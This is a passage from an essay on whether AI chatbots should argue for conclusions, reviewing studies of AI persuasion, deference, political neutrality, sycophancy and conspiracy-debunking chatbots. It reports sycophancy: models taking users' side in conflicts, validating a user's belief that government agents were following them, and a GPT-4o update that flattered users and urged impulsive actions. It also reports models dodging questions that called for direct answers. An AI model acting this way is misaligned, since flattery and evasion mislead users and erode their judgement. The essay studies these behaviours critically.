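The last row is too optimistic, because if one person misses a flaw, others probably will too. Still, the table suggests that the harm comes mainly from people taking an AI's word, and that an AI could do more of this harm by stating its conclusion without reasons than by arguing for it. An AI that only listed facts would also spread its mistakes if it gave everyone the same false ones.

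The case for restraint also depends on who a mistake affects. A parent deciding whether to vaccinate her child benefits from being right 95% of the time, whatever the majority thinks. Voters in a referendum all live with the same outcome, so the majority's accuracy matters more to them than their own. The argument is therefore strongest in politics, but even there it applies only to the extent that voters would otherwise have thought independently.

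These sums leave out another drawback of persuasion. People who disagree with the majority have a motive to look for its mistakes. If nearly everyone agrees because they heard the same argument, a mistake could last a long time before anybody looks for it.

### Who controls the arguments

Shared mistakes can be innocent, but someone also decides what a chatbot argues for. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, thinks that some worries about persuasive AI may be overblown. The central danger, on this account, is that a small number of powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", meaning the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss moral, political and social issues. The reasoning might go:

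1. Whoever sets an AI system's aims can decide which conclusions it argues for.
2. If a few systems do much of the arguing, the people who control them supply a large share of the arguments in circulation.
3. It is dangerous for a few people to have that much control, even if they currently use it to spread the truth, because they may change their aims or lose control to someone worse.
4. So there is a reason to want AI systems that don't argue for conclusions, even true ones.

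The second premise can hold even if an AI wins few debates, because people repeat arguments they have heard. A chatbot can therefore affect a dinner-table conversation between two people who have never used it.

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes gave an early version of this argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She wrote that people generally want to preserve their ideologies and impose them on others, but face many obstacles, and that ideas change as they pass between people. Highly persuasive AI might remove many of these obstacles and so favour the ideologies that spread most aggressively. People who feared manipulation by someone else's AI would then have a reason to keep themselves and their children away from opposing views. Barnes thought that, in the extreme case, this could lead to stable authoritarianism, or to groups so isolated that they could hardly cooperate.

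An AI could be persuasive without superhuman eloquence. Barnes noted that the supply of personal attention limits persuasion, since friends and partners probably influence people much more than advertisements do. A company could provide that attention cheaply through AI companions, tutors and assistants. It could also afford to train these systems. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI and report their opinions afterward. She also doubted that good intentions would solve the problem, because a developer who carefully tries to make a system truthful may still build in today's biases and assumptions.

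She also had doubts about her own argument. She knew of no clear examples of easy, scalable ways to influence people, and thought most past alarms about declining public reasoning had been mistaken. She guessed the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from AI systems that seek power for themselves. Some of these doubts now look weaker, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems beat even championship debaters at changing minds. But Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cautions that this ability may be hard to turn into real-world influence. Outside an experiment, people have to choose to have the conversation, and they hear from other sources before and after it.

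A deeper problem is that the argument applies to more than persuasion. Whoever sets a system's aims also decides which facts it lists, which questions it declines and what it calls controversial. A rule against persuasion leaves that power in place, and a developer who wanted to abuse it could drop the rule. If concentrated control is the danger, it makes more sense to reduce that concentration, for instance by having several competing systems and making developers disclose the aims they set.

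The rule does have the advantage that outsiders can check it more easily. To find out whether a chatbot argues only for true conclusions, an auditor has to know which conclusions are true, and on political questions people could dispute the auditor's answers. Checking whether a chatbot argues at all is easier. A public used to chatbots that never take sides might also notice sooner if one started to. This is a good reason for restraint in politics, where a change in a chatbot's aims would do the most harm and be hardest to prove, but not for silence about vaccines, because anyone can check a chatbot's claims about them against published studies.

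### An unequal exchange

When two people argue, each can test what the other says. Some researchers think that this breaks down when one of them is a machine:

1. In a conversation, people test the reasons they hear largely by arguing back.
2. People argue back less when they believe that they are talking to an AI, and some simply defer to it.
3. So an AI's arguments get less testing than a person's would, and a user who changes her mind is less likely to have done so because she examined the reasons.
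4. So an AI should sometimes hold back from arguments that it would be fine for a person to make.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) provides the main evidence that people argue back less. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or in the evening. The researchers told some of them that their partner was a person and others that it was an AI. A language model wrote the replies in both cases, with instructions to move people towards the opposite of their starting view, so only the label differed.

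People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as hard-coded or doubted that an AI could hold an opinion, and people get little satisfaction from arguing with someone they think won't change their mind. Arguing makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, so those who argued less were easier to persuade.

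Further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, people argued more and the AI lost some of its advantage over a supposed human. The AI also lost its advantage when participants got a message they couldn't reply to.

Deference is harder to study in a laboratory. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a team from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, looked for it in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They had Claude models rate each conversation for "disempowerment potential", meaning its potential to distort the user's beliefs, or to have the user hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Their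 main estimates were:

- Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.
- About one user conversation in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.
- Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development.
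- In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that the user had acted against their own values.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Their figures for actual harm are probably too low, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. The ratings are rough, though. On a sample that people also rated, the model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels.

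The study supports the claim that some people defer to AI. Users who asked Claude for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner was abusive, rarely pushed back. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it almost at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, so a developer can't count on users to object.

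The study by Sharma and colleagues is much weaker evidence for a no-persuasion rule. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by sycophantically validating them, such as by confirming a user's suspicion that government agents were following them. It invented facts less often. Sharma and colleagues give a conversation their lowest rating for distorting beliefs if the AI corrects the user's misunderstandings, and a higher rating if the AI fails to challenge them. A rule that stopped Claude from arguing with these users would make the problem worse. The case for restraint is stronger when users ask a chatbot to judge someone they know, because the chatbot has heard only one side and the user may act on its answer.

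Other experiments cast doubt on the second premise. Dolan's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (2025) reports a study in which talking with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories and other questionable ideas, whether they thought it was a machine or a person. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes an experiment at the University of Michigan in which 482 American adults made a choice in an imagined dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. An AI response that agreed with them made them more confident, but one that challenged their reasoning did not significantly lower their confidence, so they were hardly deferring to the AI.

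Differences between the studies may explain some of this. The Michigan participants read a response to their reasoning instead of arguing through a long conversation, and Tomaino found no special advantage for AI when people couldn't reply. People may also hold firmer views about infidelity than about when to go to the gym. The conspiracy result is harder to explain away, and it suggests that for some beliefs, the content of the argument matters more than how the arguer is labeled.

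Where people do argue back less, this can help them when the chatbot is right, but it leaves them just as open to persuasion when it is wrong. Much of what people say in an argument defends what they already thought, so someone who stops defending her view for a few minutes may be better able to recognize that she is wrong.

Her openness may also come from misunderstanding the chatbot's aim. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes work by Tormala and Lu, who found that people were more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI had written them. People thought the AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. If a chatbot argues for a conclusion while users assume it isn't trying to persuade them, it gets trust it hasn't earned. It could avoid this by saying plainly that it is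 arguing for something.

Tomaino's results suggest another remedy, which is to tell users that the AI can change its position and invite them to try to change it. But the claim has to be true. MIT Sloan, the business school, reports a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The more they challenged it, the more strongly it defended its original answer. The people who told Tomaino that an AI's position is fixed would have been right about that model, and inviting them to argue with it would have misled them.

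## Can an AI avoid influencing the people it talks to?

Every argument for restraint depends on an AI being able to avoid influencing its users. The main objection to the no-persuasion rule is that no AI can do this. In any reply, a chatbot has to choose which facts to include and how to order them, and these choices affect what the user ends up believing. If no reply is neutral, an AI can't follow a rule to inform people without influencing them.

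### Renting or buying a home

The objection applies to everyday questions as well as political ones, and to answers that contain nothing false. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she should rent a flat or buy one. She can rent for $2,000 a month, or buy a similar flat for $400,000 by putting down $80,000 and borrowing the rest for 30 years at a fixed 6%. Owning would add about $10,000 a year in taxes, insurance and repairs. She expects to move in five years, and selling would cost 6% of the price.

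The chatbot could tell her that the mortgage payment is $1,919 a month, which is less than the rent, that it will stay the same while rents usually rise, and that in five years she will have paid off about $22,000 of the loan. Or it could tell her that she will pay about $93,000 in interest over those five years, that taxes, insurance and repairs will add over $800 a month, and that if she then sells the flat for what she paid, the sale will cost her $24,000, which is more than she will have paid off. Both answers are true, but the first makes buying look prudent and the second makes it look like a waste of money.

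If the chatbot included all of these facts, it would still have to put them in order. "You'd pay off $22,000, but $93,000 would go on interest" sounds like advice to rent. Swapping the two halves makes it sound more like advice to buy. The chatbot also chooses what to emphasise. Owning would take about $25 a day more out of her pocket than renting. That is the same as $45,000 over five years, but the larger figure is more alarming.

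The chatbot can also influence her decision by how confidently it states each point. It might say that prices could rise, though nobody can be sure, and that she will certainly have to pay for repairs. This is true, but it expresses doubt only about the benefit of buying. The choice of forecast matters even more. If her savings would earn 4% a year and her rent wouldn't change, buying would leave her about $35,000 better off after five years if prices rise by 5% a year. If they rise by 2%, she would be about $30,000 worse off. Both forecasts are plausible, so a chatbot that mentions only one has nearly made the decision for her.

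It would be fairer to tell her that, on these assumptions, buying comes out ahead if prices rise by more than about 3.4% a year, and let her judge how likely that is. Even this answer treats the decision as financial, when she may care more about not having a landlord.

The chatbot could also decline to answer and suggest a financial adviser, so she keeps whatever leaning she already had. Whether this counts as influence depends on what we compare it with. Her beliefs will differ from those a good answer would have given her, but they will be much the same as if she had never asked.

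### Approximating political neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, develop the objection for politics. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why no AI system can fully achieve it:

- Neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility, so it already puts some values ahead of others.
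- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is also a political position.
- Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can confirm that a system is neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully discern the intentions behind it.
- Developers train models on data and ratings from people with biases. Models also answer partly at random, so one that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

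The point about moderate views is a problem for an AI that takes a position midway between two parties, but not for one that describes both positions and endorses neither. The point about bias in training is harder to avoid, because it applies even if the developer wants only neutrality.

Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it:

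| Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | Users may miss something they need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | The system says something related without answering | A stray fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The system presents all reasonable viewpoints | Someone has to decide which are reasonable, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
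| Output transparency | The system labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The system treats all users and similar topics alike | It can't tailor its answers, which may still be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's own leanings | It reinforces what users already think |
| System transparency | The developer documents the system's overall slant | Users who know about the slant may still move towards it |
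| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different slants compete | Users get contradictory answers and need to know each system's slant |

These approximations conflict, because uniform neutrality requires a system to ignore who the user is, while reflective neutrality requires it to adapt to her. A promise of neutrality is therefore vague unless the developer specifies which kind.

Too much caution can also be a failure. Fisher and colleagues asked models for opinions on statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought called for direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented a range of viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time. On ordinary political questions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99% of its answers, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek,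 took a side in 21%. The models are now old, and GPT-4o graded the answers, but the test shows that models that answer differently can each look neutral to some people.

### Slants that nobody asked for

In the home-buying example, the chatbot's choices might not affect a user who knows a lot about mortgages. But experiments suggest that such choices do affect people, even when nobody has asked for a slant.

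Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers either told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, told it to maintain that feminism had gone too far, or gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their views without talking to an AI, and everyone answered the question again at the end.

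Compared with the control group, people whose AI had no assigned position moved 0.37 points towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough. People whose AI had instructions to hold that view moved 0.96 points towards it, and those whose AI had instructions to hold the opposite view moved 0.38 points the other way. So the model influenced people even without instructions to take a side, and it had more influence when its instructions matched its own tendency. Frantzi and colleagues tested only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. They also accept that there may be fewer good arguments that feminism has gone too far than that it has not gone far enough.

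Written facts can have a similar effect. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* describes a study in which 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, either in GPT-4o's default summaries or in the Wikipedia entries. Dolan (2026) writes in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that the study suggests chatbots can shift people's opinions even when they answer neutral questions accurately. The researchers called the effects modest, though they could add up for someone who uses chatbots often. The comparison with Wikipedia can't show which source was slanted, since Wikipedia's editors also had to choose what to include.

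People may not notice this kind of influence. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, people wrote about social questions while an AI suggested slanted ways to complete their sentences, and their own attitudes moved towards the AI's. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* and says few people realise it is happening. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who unknowingly used a liberal or conservative model moved towards its bias, whether they were Democrats or Republicans.

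### Agreement as influence

A chatbot can influence users even by agreeing with them. In the University of Michigan experiment that Gadget reported, agreement raised people's confidence, while disagreement did not significantly lower it. If both results hold more generally, a chatbot that agreed with half of its users and challenged the other half would still make them more confident on average, even if it had no preferred answer. The dilemmas in the experiment had no objectively right answer, so the added confidence didn't come from people discovering that they were right. Participants whom the AI challenged also found it more machine-like and were less interested in using it for similar conversations, which gives developers a commercial reason to make their systems agree.

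In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first showed 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that did one or the other. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

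In the imagined conflicts, people who got the endorsing reply rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right than those who got the critical one, and 1 to 1.5 points less willing to make repairs. In the live conversations, the differences were smaller, at about 1 point and half a point. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. Yet people rated the endorsing replies better and were more willing to return to the AI that gave them. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

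These experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the endorsement and how much from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues left it out because they found that people often took "neutral" responses as implicitly affirming them, which is evidence that neutral replies are hard to write. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, describe a user who writes "I think X. What should I do?" A chatbot that offers suggestions without questioning X can seem to accept it. Participants often called even the openly sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". Users may therefore mistake a repetition of their own opinion for an independent check on it.

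An AI system can influence its users without anyone intending it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

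OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy, but its pre-release checks didn't test for it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it.

In the voice experiment, Frantzi and colleagues had another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, look for sycophancy in the transcripts. They defined it as reinforcing the user's opinion without really challenging it, whether by agreeing or by softening disagreement until it had no force. Sycophantic conversations, however, did not change people's opinions more than other conversations did. This result did not depend on people's initial opinions, although it should have if flattery pushes people further toward the side they already favor. But people who had sycophantic conversations found the AI more persuasive, enjoyed talking to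 it more, and thought it agreed with them more.

Users are poor judges of how much an AI has influenced them. When GPT-4o had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it changed the subject in 55% of conversations, compared with 21% to 27% in the other groups. It engaged with the reasons given by 92% of the people who agreed with it, but only 24.5% of those who disagreed. Yet it almost always praised and validated people, and they found it about as persuasive as the versions that argued better.

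Frantzi and colleagues found so few conversations without sycophancy that a modest effect on opinions would have been hard to detect. They also asked people for their opinions, whereas researchers in the other two experiments asked people how confident they were or how right they had been. Flattery may make people more confident in a view without changing which view they hold.

### Effect and aim

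The evidence suggests that an AI will influence many of the people it talks to, but it doesn't follow that it has to aim to influence them. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he thought neutrality of effect was impossible because schools, for example, inevitably shift the social climate. But a school can still avoid trying to turn its pupils into socialists.

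The same distinction applies to the user who is thinking of buying a flat. A mortgage lender's chatbot has an aim if the lender told it to favour buying. A chatbot that gives her the costs, the forecasts and the break-even point will still influence her, but it need not have chosen them to lead her to a particular conclusion. The difference may show if she still prefers to buy after hearing the figures, because a chatbot trying to change her mind will then look for another argument, which one that only aimed to inform her has no need to do.

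Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully discern a decision-maker's intent. This is a fair worry about politicians. But an AI developer has a record of the instructions it gave its model and the rewards it used in training, and could show that record to an auditor. The record will not reveal every slant, but an unintended slant has no bearing on what the developer intended.

The distinction weakens once a developer knows about an effect. If a company learns that its model moves people towards one side on feminism, and leaves the model alone because it likes the result, it might as well have aimed for it. But to correct the effect, the company needs some idea of what effect would be acceptable.

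*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens give their opinions on a set of policies, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts, and then give their opinions again. Hewitt and colleagues took the results for 65 proposals from four American polls, then had 4,088 American adults each talk to one of six AI models, either about some of those proposals or, in a control group, about travel.

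About 44% of the people who discussed the proposals with the models said the conversation had changed their views, although nobody had told the models to persuade. Average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the polls, and the control group showed no sign of this. The polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the AI conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues warn developers against training models to match the polls, because an AI could produce the same shifts by very different means. The comparison works better for spotting a model whose influence looks unusual.

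A no-persuasion rule can therefore survive the objection if it restricts what an AI aims at and leaves its unintended effects to be measured. But that rule would permit flattery. A sycophantic chatbot pleases the user because its training rewarded that, without aiming at any particular belief, and her growing confidence is a side effect. The rule might even encourage flattery, because a chatbot that isn't allowed to argue with people can do little except agree or keep quiet. In the experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, GPT-4o was sycophantic in 98% of conversations when it had no position to maintain, and in about 87% when it had one.

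So the rule would have to forbid an AI to choose its words to lead the user to a particular belief or to win her approval. Suppose the user says that buying is always better because rent is money thrown away. The chatbot would have to tell her that this is wrong, since about four-fifths of what she would pay the bank in five years is interest, which she won't get back either. It could give her the figures, but it couldn't keep looking for new arguments until she agreed.

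## What do people gain when an AI argues against a false belief?

Researchers instructed a chatbot called DebunkBot to talk people out of conspiracy theories, which a rule against persuasion would forbid. The chatbot keeps answering people's reasons for believing a theory until the conversation ends. The researchers compared these conversations with unrelated chats and, later, with a plain list of facts, so their experiments give some idea of what users would lose if assistants only informed them.

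Many psychologists had thought it hopeless to argue people out of conspiracy theories. They held that people adopt these theories to satisfy needs, such as feeling in control or unique, so evidence has little effect on them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, proposed a simpler explanation, that believers had rarely heard a good enough answer. A committed believer often knows more about the theory than the sceptic who argues with him. Two people may also believe the same theory for different reasons, so a general rebuttal can fail to address either person's reasons.

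### The first experiments

The two main experiments, both with American adults, went as follows:

1. Each participant described a conspiracy theory that they found convincing, and then the evidence that had led them to it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100.
3. The researchers passed the participant's reasons and rating to the model and told it to "very effectively persuade" the participant to give up the theory.
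4. The participant and the model exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average.
5. The participant rated the same sentence again.

The researchers assigned 60% of the believers in the first experiment to this conversation. The others had a similar conversation about a neutral subject, such as firefighters or whether dogs are better than cats. Everybody knew they were talking to an AI.

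Because the model had each participant's reasons, it could answer them directly. *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) gives some examples. One participant doubted that aeroplanes had brought down the twin towers, because jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. The model replied that the fuel can reach 1,832 degrees Fahrenheit, at which steel loses its strength. This reply disputes the participant's inference without disputing his fact. Another participant thought that Princess Diana had been killed so that Prince Charles could remarry, and the model pointed out that Charles waited eight years to remarry.

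In the first experiment, people who argued with the AI lost 16.8 points more confidence in their theory than the control group did, and in the second they lost 12.3 points more. Both differences are about a fifth of the confidence people began with. After the conversation in the first experiment, 27% of the people who argued with the AI rated their confidence below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

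The effect lasted for at least two months. When Costello and colleagues contacted the participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, the participants' beliefs had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points. The conversations also reduced confidence in theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election by 10.6 points. The effect was smaller among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world, though even at the top of that scale confidence fell by an estimated 5.8 points.

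In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the article (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). The analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the article described, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 the team posted corrected files to its archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The samples shrank slightly, to 748 and 1,346 people, and the average fall in belief stayed at about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The more detailed estimates from 2024 may be slightly off, but the main effect doesn't seem to depend on the errors.

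The team also hired a professional fact-checker, who rated all 128 claims the model made in a set of representative conversations and found 127 true, one misleading and none false. This suggests that the model rarely invented evidence, but it is little evidence of whether the model left any out. Breakey's Anna, who keeps quiet about facts that might help the other side, would get a perfect score from a fact-checker who looked at her claims one at a time. Omissions were a real possibility in this study because the researchers had told the model to argue for one conclusion.

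A few participants named a theory that was true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The model had the same instructions to argue against these theories, but it did not significantly lower people's belief in them, and the difference from its effect on the other theories was statistically significant. Only 1.2% of participants named a true theory, so the estimate is very imprecise, but it suggests that the conversations didn't work by making people doubt whatever the AI argued against.

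### Which part does the work?

Many features of a conversation with DebunkBot might change a person's mind. The model offers evidence, but it is also polite and patient and shows interest in what the person thinks, and people may regard a machine as impartial. In October 2024, outside experts told Undark that researchers were still working out why the chatbot did better than earlier attempts (*Could AI Help Curb Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*).

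In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand randomly assigned 1,297 people to different versions of a conversation, including eight debunking conversations with GPT-4 that each changed some feature. Belief fell by a similar amount in most of the versions. In a later paper, the team concludes from these variations that the relevant facts and evidence are the key to reducing belief.

The arguments don't seem to depend on people regarding the machine as impartial. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), the study by Boissin, Costello and colleagues that Dolan reported, presented the chatbot to some of its 955 participants as a human expert, and the arguments also worked on people who took it for a person. The method isn't limited to conspiracy theories either, since some participants discussed poorly supported beliefs that didn't involve a conspiracy.

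The "AI" label may even make chatbots less persuasive. The full title of *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* continues "Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI". The 2024 experiments are consistent with this, since people who distrusted AI still changed their minds, but less than people who trusted it.

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 people who believed such theories. A chatbot argued with some of them, discussed an unrelated topic with others, and told the rest that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory without giving counter-arguments. Arguing reduced belief more than either alternative. The condemnation resembles the flat-Earth reply that OpenAI rejected in 2024, which called the idea a misconception without saying why. OpenAI may have been right to reject that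 reply, but the result suggests that OpenAI should have replaced it with an argument.

These findings support the view that the evidence matters, but they don't quite show that people examined it. The replies in the 2024 experiments often ran to hundreds of words, and a reader who can't check a page of details may give in because the writer seems to know a lot. Costello and colleagues argue that their participants did think about the arguments, because beliefs that change for superficial reasons usually change back, and these hadn't after two months. That inference is reasonable, but asking people to explain why they changed their minds would be a better test.

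### Arguing when little is known

DebunkBot's success with old theories might depend on the decades of rebuttals in the model's training data, and a three-day-old theory has no such rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on conspiracy theories about two shootings, within days of each. A gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania in July 2024, and another gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah in September 2025.

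The researchers recruited American adults online, asked what they thought had happened, and used a language model to select those whose answers were or might be conspiratorial. This left 472 people in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment. About half talked for at least five rounds with a Google model told to persuade them. The rest either debated cats versus dogs with the same model or read a fact sheet with 15 fact-checked points and their sources.

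Both shootings happened after the models' training had ended, so the researchers put what was known in the instructions. They separated confirmed facts, rumours that investigators had disproved, and open questions, such as the motive of the man who shot Trump. In the Kirk experiment, the model could also search the web to verify facts.

The table shows how much more people's ratings changed after the debunking conversation than after each alternative, in points out of 100.

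| | Trump: compared with unrelated chat | Trump: compared with fact sheet | Kirk: compared with unrelated chat | Kirk: compared with fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in their own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | −3.2* | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| Belief in hidden or undisclosed factors | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4* | −0.1* | +5.1 | +2.2* |

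*Not statistically significant.

The seven-point fall in belief is about half of what the team found in 2024. The comparison is loose because the 2024 experiments included only people who rated their belief in their theory at 50 or higher, which left more room for it to fall. The effect did not differ reliably between Republicans and Democrats, although Republicans believed the theories more strongly to begin with. Trust in the official explanation of the attack on Trump barely changed, perhaps because hardly any official explanation existed.

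New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* repeats Cornell University's claim that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. This is true of people's confidence in their own theories, but the ratio is large and unstable because the fact sheet lowered that confidence by only about 1.4 points in one experiment and 1 point in the other. The chatbot was less than twice as effective as the fact sheet at reducing belief in a cover-up of the Trump attack.

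Still, this experiment comes closer than the team's others to comparing persuading with informing. The fact sheet gave people accurate, sourced information and left them to draw their own conclusions, as a no-persuasion rule would require. It helped them much less than the chatbot did. But besides trying to persuade, the chatbot responded to what each person said, while the fact sheet was the same for everyone. A third group could have talked to a chatbot that answered their questions from the same 15 facts without trying to change their minds. If that chatbot did as well as DebunkBot, the benefit would come from conversation, and people would lose very little under a no-persuasion rule.

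The model argued differently about the two events. When discussing the attack on Trump, it relied less on facts and reasoning than in conversations about old conspiracy theories. It spent more of its sentences saying how much was still unknown, recommending credible sources, and asking questions such as what evidence would change the person's mind. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in those conversations the model argued much as it did about old theories. Costello and colleagues based these comparisons on another language model's classification of each sentence, which matched the majority judgement of human coders about 92% of the time in a sample they checked.

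In the Kirk conversations, though, the AI also spent more time on the harm that conspiracy theories do. One example the researchers give is the remark that unfounded theories disrespect the victims and their families. That may be a reason to stop spreading a theory, but it isn't evidence that the theory is false. Like the story about the dying child, though more mildly, the remark makes the listener ashamed of a belief without showing her what is wrong with it. The classification can't show how much such remarks contributed, because the researchers didn't vary them.

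### Later events

If people learn something general from these conversations, they should be harder to mislead about the next event. The team tested this twice and got conflicting results.

Two months after the first attack on Trump, another gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors charged him with attempted assassination. The researchers questioned 270 of the original believers about the second incident. Those who had argued with DebunkBot had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth, compared with the two control groups combined.

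The second test had more than three times as many people. About two and a half weeks after Kirk's death, a man attacked a Mormon church in Michigan, and 872 of the believers from the Kirk experiment answered questions about it. Those who had argued with DebunkBot were no less suspicious about the attack than the others. They scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as that small secret groups control world politics. But this difference was barely significant, and when the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned, it shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

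Costello and colleagues also estimated that about 12% of any change in a person's beliefs about Kirk's death showed up a month later in their beliefs about the church attack, and 19% in their general conspiracy beliefs. They call this only suggestive, because it is a correlation and something else could have influenced both sets of answers.

The 2024 study had found a similar spillover. Belief in 15 other well-known conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points after the conversation, and most of that drop remained two months later. So there may be a general effect, but it is small. It is also hard to interpret, because people can score lower on a list of false theories by reasoning better or by becoming more dismissive of anything that sounds like a conspiracy. That dismissiveness would also lead them to doubt real conspiracies, such as MK Ultra.

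### Health beliefs

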